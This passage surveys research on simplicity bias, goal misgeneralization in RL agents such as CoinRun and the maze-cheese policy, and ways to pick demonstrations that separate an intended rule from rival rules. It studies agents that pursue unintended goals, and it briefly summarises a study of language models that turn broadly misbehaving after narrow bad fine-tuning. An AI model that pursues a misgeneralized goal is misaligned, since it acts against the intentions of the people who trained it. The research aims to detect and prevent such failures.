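When two features predict equally well, networks tend to use the simpler one, which is called simplicity bias. In 2020, Harshay Shah and four colleagues joined pairs of pictures into single images. One class showed a handwritten 0 beside a car, and the other a handwritten 1 beside a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network Shah's team trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks and several standard methods for making networks more robust gave the same result. The 2026 work describes a method that does get networks to use the vehicles.

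*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical explanation of why a one-layer network favours features that separate the classes with a simple boundary. Training adjusts each weight in small steps. For a feature with a simple boundary, the steps keep pushing the weights in the same direction. For a feature that needs a more complicated boundary, the steps fluctuate and partly cancel. The simple feature's weights therefore stay larger, and that feature comes to dominate the network's decisions. In image tasks that depend on texture, the paper also found that networks relied on a few coarse features even though many fine-grained ones together predicted better.

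Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a quantitative prediction. They suppose that a network behaves like a learner that minimises description length, the same principle as the MDL cost in ILP. Given $N$ training examples, such a learner picks the predictor $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfections cost. The learner pays for complexity once and for inaccuracy with every example. If a simple predictor 1 competes with a complex but more accurate predictor 2, the learner should switch at

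$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

Suppose that recognising a shape takes 1,000 bits more than recognising a colour, and that shape always predicts the label. If colour predicts the label 90% of the time, relying on it adds 0.47 bits per example, and the learner switches from colour to shape after about 2,100 examples. If colour is right 98% of the time, the learner switches after about 7,100. If colour is always right, relying on it adds no bits, so the learner never switches. This last case is like CoinRun with the coin always at the end, and the 98% case is a little like CoinRun with 2% of the coins moved. But this is an analogy, because Marty and colleagues tested image classifiers, not agents.

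Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also contained a colour that correlated with the answer and a watermark, which was a pattern in the last column of pixels that depended on where the image supposedly came from. To estimate $L(p)$ for one feature, they shuffled the other features to make them uninformative, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up the excess prediction error from before the network had fully learned the feature. On this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

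They then trained new networks on the unshuffled images and checked which feature each one used, by shuffling that feature in the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. When colour competed with digit shape, networks used colour with little data and shape with more. When shape competed with the watermarks, which were more predictive but took longer to learn, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks as data increased. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The watermarks fail on images from a new source, so in that case more data made the networks less reliable. Muggleton's method behaves similarly when repeated demonstrations strengthen a restriction that the demonstrator never intended.

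The result has limits. The networks switched features gradually and used a mixture near the switching point, whereas the theory assumes that each predictor uses entirely separate features. All the tests used variations on one set of images. Marty and colleagues also measured simplicity by training networks rather than by defining a simple rule independently, so they showed that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when the features compete. To apply the theory to CoinRun, someone would have to measure how quickly an agent learns "coin" and "right" separately.

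The training algorithm also affects which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm, on images of digits with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent led to better use of the digit when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because Muon learned both features at once while gradient descent concentrated on the pixel. So a stronger preference for the dominant feature helps when that feature is the intended one and hurts when it is spurious. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise found that different tasks call for different strengths of simplicity bias, and noted that researchers had mostly applied existing measures of this bias to small models.

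Some evidence also comes from language models. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to infer arithmetic rules from examples. The model succeeded on a kind of rule it hadn't trained on only when that rule was exceptionally simple. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A few good examples seemed to cure them almost at once, but the effect depended largely on response length, an incidental feature like the colour of the coin. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, the models again went back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

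### How training history shapes a goal

Symbolic learners usually start each task afresh, whereas large AI systems go through several stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how earlier stages affect later behaviour. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on one of 12 objects. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, producing 96 more agents. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 trials per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

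The agents chose mostly consistently between two unfamiliar objects, even though they had only ever seen one goal at a time. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite when their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both teams trained agents in mazes with the same learning algorithm, so even such a basic preference can depend on the details of the objects or the network.

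Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned little about the new one. Brown and Young model this with a few hidden values, one for each feature, that training adjusts. A matrix $S$ describes how strongly the network responds to each feature. After training on a goal with features $\phi^{(g)}$, starting from zero, the value of another object $\phi'$ as a fraction of the goal's value is

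$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^\top \phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^\top \phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose shape counts four times as much as colour, and an agent trains on red crosses until a red cross is worth 1, with 0.8 for being a cross and 0.2 for being red. The agent next trains on blue crosses. A blue cross is already worth 0.8, so training adds only the missing 0.2, split in the same proportions, with 0.16 for being a cross and 0.04 for being blue. A blue cross is now worth 1, but a red cross is worth 1.16. The agent still prefers its first goal, although its most recent training concerned only the second. If it had trained on blue crosses alone, blue would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.04.

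Brown and Young fitted one version of this model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It used 57 parameters to describe all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments used a single architecture and one training run per agent.

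### How far the comparison with symbolic learners holds

Measurements support several parts of the comparison. Networks trained on ambiguous data settle on some features over others, often consistently, and which features they use depends on how easily they learn each one, how much data they have and what they learned before. Saying that a CoinRun agent "has the rule `rightmost`", or that it chose this rule because it was shortest, is an analogy, and there are at least four reasons to doubt how far the analogy holds.

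A network doesn't choose from an explicit list of rules, but it still has a version space because it can express many functions that fit its training data. For small problems, researchers can list the candidates. De Haan and colleagues treated each of $n$ inputs as either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives $2^n$ candidates, and trained one network that could act on any of them. They found the correct set of causes in two control tasks by trying candidates out. For other problems, researchers can compare only the rules they think of. For example, "go right" and "go to the wall" would have looked the same without the wall that agents could pass through.

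Popper provably returns an optimal rule under its objective, but training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best solution by any measure. Theorems about optimal learners therefore don't automatically apply to networks, and the choice of training algorithm can reverse the result, as the experiment with Muon shows. The best evidence that ideal learners can still help predict network behavior is that the one used by Marty and colleagues predicted when real networks would switch features. This supports using description length as an approximation for similar image tasks, but assuming the same accuracy for a large agent with several stages of training would be risky.

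The vocabulary is a harder problem, because a designer decides whether the coin learner has the predicate `coin`, while a network builds its own features as it learns. Predicate invention is a partial counterpart in ILP. Researchers can measure some of the effects of a network's vocabulary. Brown and Young's matrix $S$ records which features count most and which ones the network confuses. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, much as a definition of `coin` in the background knowledge shortens every rule about coins, though they didn't test this. In all of these studies, however, the researchers chose the features themselves and varied them one at a time.

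De Haan and colleagues tested their method without separate, meaningful input features by scrambling the inputs to one control task so that each number mixed several of the original quantities. This kept all the information, but no subset of the new inputs corresponded to the true causes. The method's average reward fell from $-137$ to $-145$ when it tested candidates by running them, and from $-140$ to $-165$ when it tested them by asking the expert. For most large networks, nobody has a list of such features to start from.

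Finally, a network may not store a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction from three distances, such as the distance to the cheese from where the paths divided, was right 82.4% of the time, so the agent's goal depended partly on the situation.

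Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values could send the agent to a new location. But moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also have been guiding it towards the cheese.

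One answer is that the comparison concerns behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, and Brown and Young's scores describe most of their agents' choices without assuming one. A symbolic learner could also express a mixed goal, such as "go to the cheese if it is near, and otherwise to the corner", with two rules instead of one. But the three distances predicted the maze agent's choice only 11 percentage points better than the constant guess, so a short rule of this kind would mispredict the agent's choice in many mazes.

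## Choosing demonstrations that separate the intended rule from its rivals

Developers usually can't change a neural network's preferences among rules, but they often have some control over the demonstrations. A separating demonstration is one on which the intended rule and a rival rule give different answers. If the learner requires a perfect fit, the demonstration eliminates the rival regardless of the learner's preferences. Networks respond more gradually, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin was moved in a few training levels.

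### One more coin scene

Suppose that in a fourth scene, with a blue coin on the left and a yellow gem on the right, the demonstrator walks to the coin. The coin gives the learner a new positive example that is neither yellow nor rightmost, and the gem gives a new negative example that is both.

| What the learner can express | Rules that fit the first three scenes | After adding the blue coin | After adding the yellow gem too |
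|---|---|---|---|
| one conjunction | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| conjunctions joined by "or" | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| any rule | 64 | 32 | 16 |

Like the red coin earlier, the blue coin alone is enough for a learner restricted to single conjunctions. A learner that can use "or" still has five candidates, such as "a coin or anything yellow". All of them except `coin` select the gem, so the demonstrator rules out the other four by ignoring the gem. With one rule left, the learner's preference for specific or short rules no longer matters.

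The unrestricted learner still has 16 rules. The four scenes contain four of the eight kinds of object, and the two objects in the test scene, a yellow coin on the left and a red gem on the right, are among the other four. Four of the 16 rules select only the coin, four only the gem, four both and four neither, the same proportions as before. The fourth scene determines the answer in every case for the other two learners but gives this one no information about the test scene.

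### Teaching sets

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples are enough when a helpful teacher chooses them. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that no other rule in the learner's language fits. The teaching dimension of a language $C$ is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest rule:

$$\text{td}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \text{ teaches } c} |T|.$$

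A teaching set has to work for every learner whose rule fits the examples. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as showing the third object on the shelf to mean the `coin` rule. It also means the teacher needs to know only the learner's language, not its preferences.

For a conjunction of $r$ conditions chosen from $n$ properties, the smallest teaching set has $\min(r+1, n)$ examples. One is a positive example that has only the $r$ required properties, which shows that nothing else is required. The rest are negative examples that each lack exactly one required property, which shows that the rule requires it. (If the rule requires all $n$ properties, the teacher can leave out the positive example.) To teach "yellow coins", the demonstrator could choose a yellow coin and ignore a blue coin and a yellow gem, with all three objects on the left.

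The `coin` rule needs only two examples, and the fourth scene supplies both, so a demonstrator who started there could have skipped the first three. A plain object would also have worked as the negative example for a learner limited to conjunctions, but it would have left five rules for a learner that can use "or". A teacher who is unsure of the learner's language therefore does better to reject an object that has all the coincidental properties. If the learner can express any rule, the teacher must show every kind of object: 8 examples for three properties and 1,024 for ten.

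A simple rule can take many demonstrations to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a language equivalent to one with the rule "fetch anything" and, for each object, the rule "fetch anything except this object". With 100 objects, each fetched object eliminates one rival to "fetch anything", so the teacher has to show all 100. A single refusal, of the excluded object, teaches any other rule, so removing "fetch anything" from the language lowers its teaching dimension from 100 to 1. A demonstrator is unlikely to show all 100 objects, so whether the learner adds an unintended exception depends on its preferences among the remaining rules.

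When the intended rule joins alternatives with "or", as "coins or gems" does, the teacher can teach each alternative separately. Goldman and Kearns show that this takes at most one example per condition plus one per alternative, which makes four here. However, the learner has to know that there are only two alternatives. Otherwise it could add a third, such as "anything yellow on the far right", that none of the examples contradicts.

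Finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem. Each example eliminates some rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. This is NP-hard in general, but a teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals gets a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. This method needs a complete list of the rivals at the start.

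### Near misses and questions

A negative example that closely resembles the positive ones is called a near miss. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) traces the idea to the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who proposed it in 1970 for teaching concepts such as "arch". An arch has two pillars with a gap between them and a roof on top. A tower of cubes is so different that it teaches little about what makes an arch. Two touching pillars under a roof differ from an arch only in the missing gap, so the learner can infer that the gap matters. Winston used the same example in his MIT lecture *Learning* (2010) to illustrate learning from single, well-chosen cases.

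Rabold and colleagues use near misses to explain to a person what a program has learned. Their algorithm replaces a condition in the learned rule with its opposite and searches for a case that satisfies the altered rule but not the original. For example, a user can see why Ian is Kate's grandfather by comparing him with Jodie, who is not her grandfather because she is not male. The user has to supply the pairs of opposites, and the near misses must come from individuals already in the background knowledge.

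This could reveal a rival that the teacher had overlooked. If the coin learner has the `rightmost` rule, it would explain that `b1` is not a target because it is on the left. The label is correct, but a teacher who wants coins would see at once that the reason is wrong.

A learner can also ask whether a particular object is a target, which Goldman and Kearns call a membership query. To be sure of identifying any rule in its language, it needs at least as many queries as the teaching dimension, because the answers themselves have to form a teaching set. After the first three coin scenes, three queries are enough to distinguish all seven conjunctions:

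| Rule | Yellow coin on the left? | Blue coin on the right? | Yellow gem on the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `coin` | yes | yes | no |
| `yellow` | yes | no | yes |
| `rightmost` | no | yes | yes |
| `coin, yellow` | yes | no | no |
| `coin, rightmost` | no | yes | no |
| `yellow, rightmost` | no | no | yes |
| all three conditions | no | no | no |

Each question splits the seven rules as evenly as possible, into three and four. The learner could instead ask about a blue coin on the left. A yes would identify the rule immediately, but a no would leave six rules. The demonstrator already knows the answer will be yes, so they can teach with one example what the learner may need three questions to find out. In the unrestricted language, there are 64 rules and each answer halves the remaining rules, so the learner needs six questions, one for each unseen kind of object.

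### Choosing examples for a tower-building robot

The experiments of Borys and Stepanova illustrate how much a good choice of examples can help. Their simulated robot builds towers of two to four blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. Stone goes at the bottom, followed by brick, glass and wood. One tower stands in the centre and the others on permitted neighbouring sites. The blocks also vary in colour and shape, but these don't affect the rule.

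Popper learns three predicates in order and adds each to the background knowledge before it learns the next:

- `target_z` gives the level on which a block belongs.
- `tower_from` defines which lists of blocks are towers. One block on its correct level counts as a tower, and so does a block followed by a tower that starts one level higher.
- `tower_site` defines where towers may stand in relation to the centre.

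The training towers had two or three levels. In the test tasks, the robot also had to build a four-level tower, using new blocks and sites that had been off limits in training. Borys and Stepanova supplied the fact that wood belongs on the fourth level, but the robot still needed a definition of a tower that worked for any height.

On average, Popper needed 40 demonstrations to learn `target_z` exactly, 166 for `tower_from` and 37 for `tower_site`, a total of 243. Borys and Stepanova reduced the total to 77 (13, 50 and 14) by choosing more informative demonstrations by hand. They count every positive or negative example in Popper's input as a demonstration, so building one tower can add to all three counts.

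This is less than a third as many examples, but whoever chose them knew the correct rules. Borys and Stepanova also specified the predicates, the three learning targets and the restrictions on Popper's language. They generated the labels from the correct rules, so the labels contained no demonstrator errors. They made negative examples by rearranging blocks, which can produce near misses such as a stone block on top of a glass one.

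With fewer examples, the robot sometimes achieved its goal using rules that were not exactly right, so even the new blocks and sites didn't separate the correct rules from every rival.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

When a program generates the training levels, it can also search for the ones that separate two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this without assuming that anyone knows the wrong goal in advance. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return, meaning the total reward with later rewards discounted. The regret is

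$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

the shortfall from the best policy for that level.

Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of levels, and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that always runs right gets 0 in those levels in the worst case, and 1 in the rest. Its average regret is only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return could produce this agent. But its largest regret is 1, while an agent that reaches the coin in every level has a largest regret of 0. Training that gets within 0.02 of the smallest possible largest regret therefore can't produce the agent that always runs right. The paper proves that the regret of an agent trained this way stays within the same margin however the mix of levels changes, as long as the levels come from the same set.

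In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them. One version can only replay levels it has already drawn, while a more flexible version also edits them. The experiments used three maze tasks and varied the share of separating levels. In two tasks, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were separating, and in the third it was reliable from about 1%. In one of the two harder tasks, where the cheese was usually in a corner, the agent learned the right goal with every regret-based method at 1%, and with some at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary led to the right goal even when only 0.001% of levels were separating, provided the adversary received exact regret values.

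Without exact values, the adversary must estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with its highest return so far on that level. This worked badly in a keys-and-chests task. Agents that trained mostly with many chests and few keys seldom did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimates didn't capture how much better they could have done. With these estimates, the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

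The method must also be able to reach separating levels. The replaying adversary can't find any if they never occur in the original mix, although an adversary that could create them by editing levels still succeeded. The reward must be correct in those levels too. This condition is harder to meet in imitation learning, which usually has no reward function to score a new level, so the demonstrator would have to act in every level the adversary proposed.

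### An agent that asked for help too late

An agent could ask for help when it meets a separating level instead of training on such levels. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin always on the far right. When the agent asked for help in levels with the coin elsewhere, a second agent trained on such levels chose the next action.

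At first the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs to decide when to ask, applying it either to the game image or to the agent's internal features. These methods did better than the first, but no better than asking at random moments, which often brought help before the agent reached the coin.

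To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program given the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to ask near ledges. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The researchers infer that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

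That may be too strong, since they took the features from one late layer, and asking near ledges was already a good strategy because many coins lay there. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined did track the cheese, perhaps because its position had varied somewhat in training. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, their finding would explain the late requests. The coin never helped the agent decide where to go in training, so a coin in the wrong place would not have made it less certain.

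A symbolic learner can have the same problem. Popper returns one rule, and if that rule is `rightmost`, it classifies the gem in the test scene as a target and the coin as a non-target. Only a learner that has kept `coin` as another possible rule can detect that the scene is ambiguous. A learner that has discarded `coin` could still detect that the scene is unusual, but it couldn't identify the question that would separate the two rules.

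### The order of the demonstrations

If a learner keeps every rule that fits, the order of the examples doesn't affect which rules remain. People and neural networks are more sensitive to order. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people learn to classify pictures of bugs as good or bad. The bugs had three yes-or-no features, which made eight kinds. A rule about one feature correctly classified six kinds, and the other two were exceptions.

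Everyone saw each kind equally often over 240 trials. One group started with no exceptions and saw more of them in each block, another saw them at a constant rate, and a third saw them mostly at the start and none at the end. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small network on each participant's exact sequence. They then tested everyone without feedback and determined which strategy best matched each set of answers.

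| Order of training | People: rule only | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 22.2% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 30.2% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 56.9% | 19.4% | 58.3% | 29.2% |

Some of this difference may come from what learners saw last. Exceptions made up half of the final block for the simple-to-complex group and none of it for the complex-to-simple group. When Rubruck and colleagues gave all the networks the same extra block at the end, the harm from complex-to-simple training disappeared, but some of the benefit from simple-to-complex training remained. They didn't run this control with people, so some of the 56.9% may have learned the exceptions and then forgotten them.

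Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit to how networks discard features. A network that learns the one-feature rule stops responding to the other two features. Training then has little effect on the weights for those features, so the features are hard to recover. A growing share of exceptions helps the network start using them again. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, the simple-to-complex order helped participants more if they had first practised a one-feature rule on other bugs than if they had practised a two-feature rule.

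This suggests that demonstrations should include separating cases late in training as well as at the start. But the exceptions refined a rule that was already right about most bugs. The experiment didn't test whether the same order helps a learner abandon a thoroughly wrong rule such as `rightmost`.

### Keeping more than one rule

A learner could also keep all the fitting rules and act only when they agree. In the test scene, three of the seven conjunctions select the coin, one selects the gem and three select nothing, so the learner stands still. A learner that uses the lgg also stands still, because if this most specific conjunction selected an object, all the more general ones would select it too.

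The advantage of keeping all seven rules is that the learner can distinguish a clear no from an open question. All seven reject an object with none of the three properties, but they disagree about the yellow coin, so the learner has a reason to ask about it. If the answer is yes, `coin`, `yellow` and `coin, yellow` remain. The learner still can't tell which is right, but all three select the coin and reject the gem, so it can act after a single question.

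This policy avoids errors only if the learner has kept the intended rule. If `coin` is missing from its vocabulary, the rules that fit the first three scenes are `yellow`, `rightmost` and `yellow, rightmost`. In a scene with a blue coin on the left and a yellow gem on the right, all three select the gem, so the learner walks to it without asking.

The rules could also vote. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, save the hypotheses that Popper finds during a single run, keeping each one that costs no more than the best so far. Each hypothesis $h$ gets a weight proportional to

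$$c_h^{\,2}\; e^{-0.0017\,m_h},$$

where $c_h$ is the fraction of training examples it classifies correctly and $m_h$ is its MDL cost. The system accepts an object if hypotheses with at least half of the total weight select it.

Suppose Popper saves `coin`, `yellow` and `rightmost` after the first three scenes. Each rule gets a third of the vote because all three fit equally well and have the same length. In the test scene, the yellow coin gets two thirds and the red gem one third, so the learner correctly walks to the coin. But if the scene had a blue coin on the left and a yellow gem on the right, the gem would get two thirds and the learner would choose wrongly. The outcome depends on which coincidental properties occur together. If the learner had saved all seven conjunctions, the yellow coin in the test scene would get only about 43% of the vote, and the learner would stand still.

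Liu and Cropper tested 37 learning problems with three cost functions each. Voting raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, but almost all of this came from the cost function that prioritises avoiding false negatives, where the gain was 11.8 points. The gain was 0.5 points with MDL and 0.2 with the function that minimises errors and then size. Saving several equally good hypotheses, rather than just one, improved accuracy in only 7 of the 111 cases. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, where rules that tie in training often make similar predictions. The experiments therefore don't show how much voting would help in a scene that separates those rules.

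### Rivals that nobody suspects

The fourth coin scene works because its designer considered both colour and position. A demonstrator who considered only colour might show the learner a blue coin on the far right. This eliminates every rule that mentions yellow, but leaves `coin`, `rightmost` and `coin, rightmost`. Showing ten more coins, each a different colour, would leave the same three rules if each coin was the rightmost object. The demonstrator could reasonably believe that the examples were varied, but the learner could still follow `rightmost` and walk to the gem.

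The methods for choosing examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. The teacher needs a list of the rivals to find a smallest teaching set. A learner that asks its own questions can find rivals the teacher missed, but only those it can express in its vocabulary and has not already discarded. Minimax-regret training doesn't require anyone to identify the wrong goal, but someone still has to build a level generator that can produce levels separating that goal from the right one.

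Random variation can also eliminate rivals that nobody has named, just as it removes coincidences from an lgg, but someone has to decide what to vary. Suppose the demonstrator varies the coins, the gems and their positions, but records every scene in the same kitchen with the coins on a wooden table. The rule "fetch coins from wooden tables" fits all the recordings, and a demonstrator who doesn't think of the table as part of the task has no reason to put a coin anywhere else.
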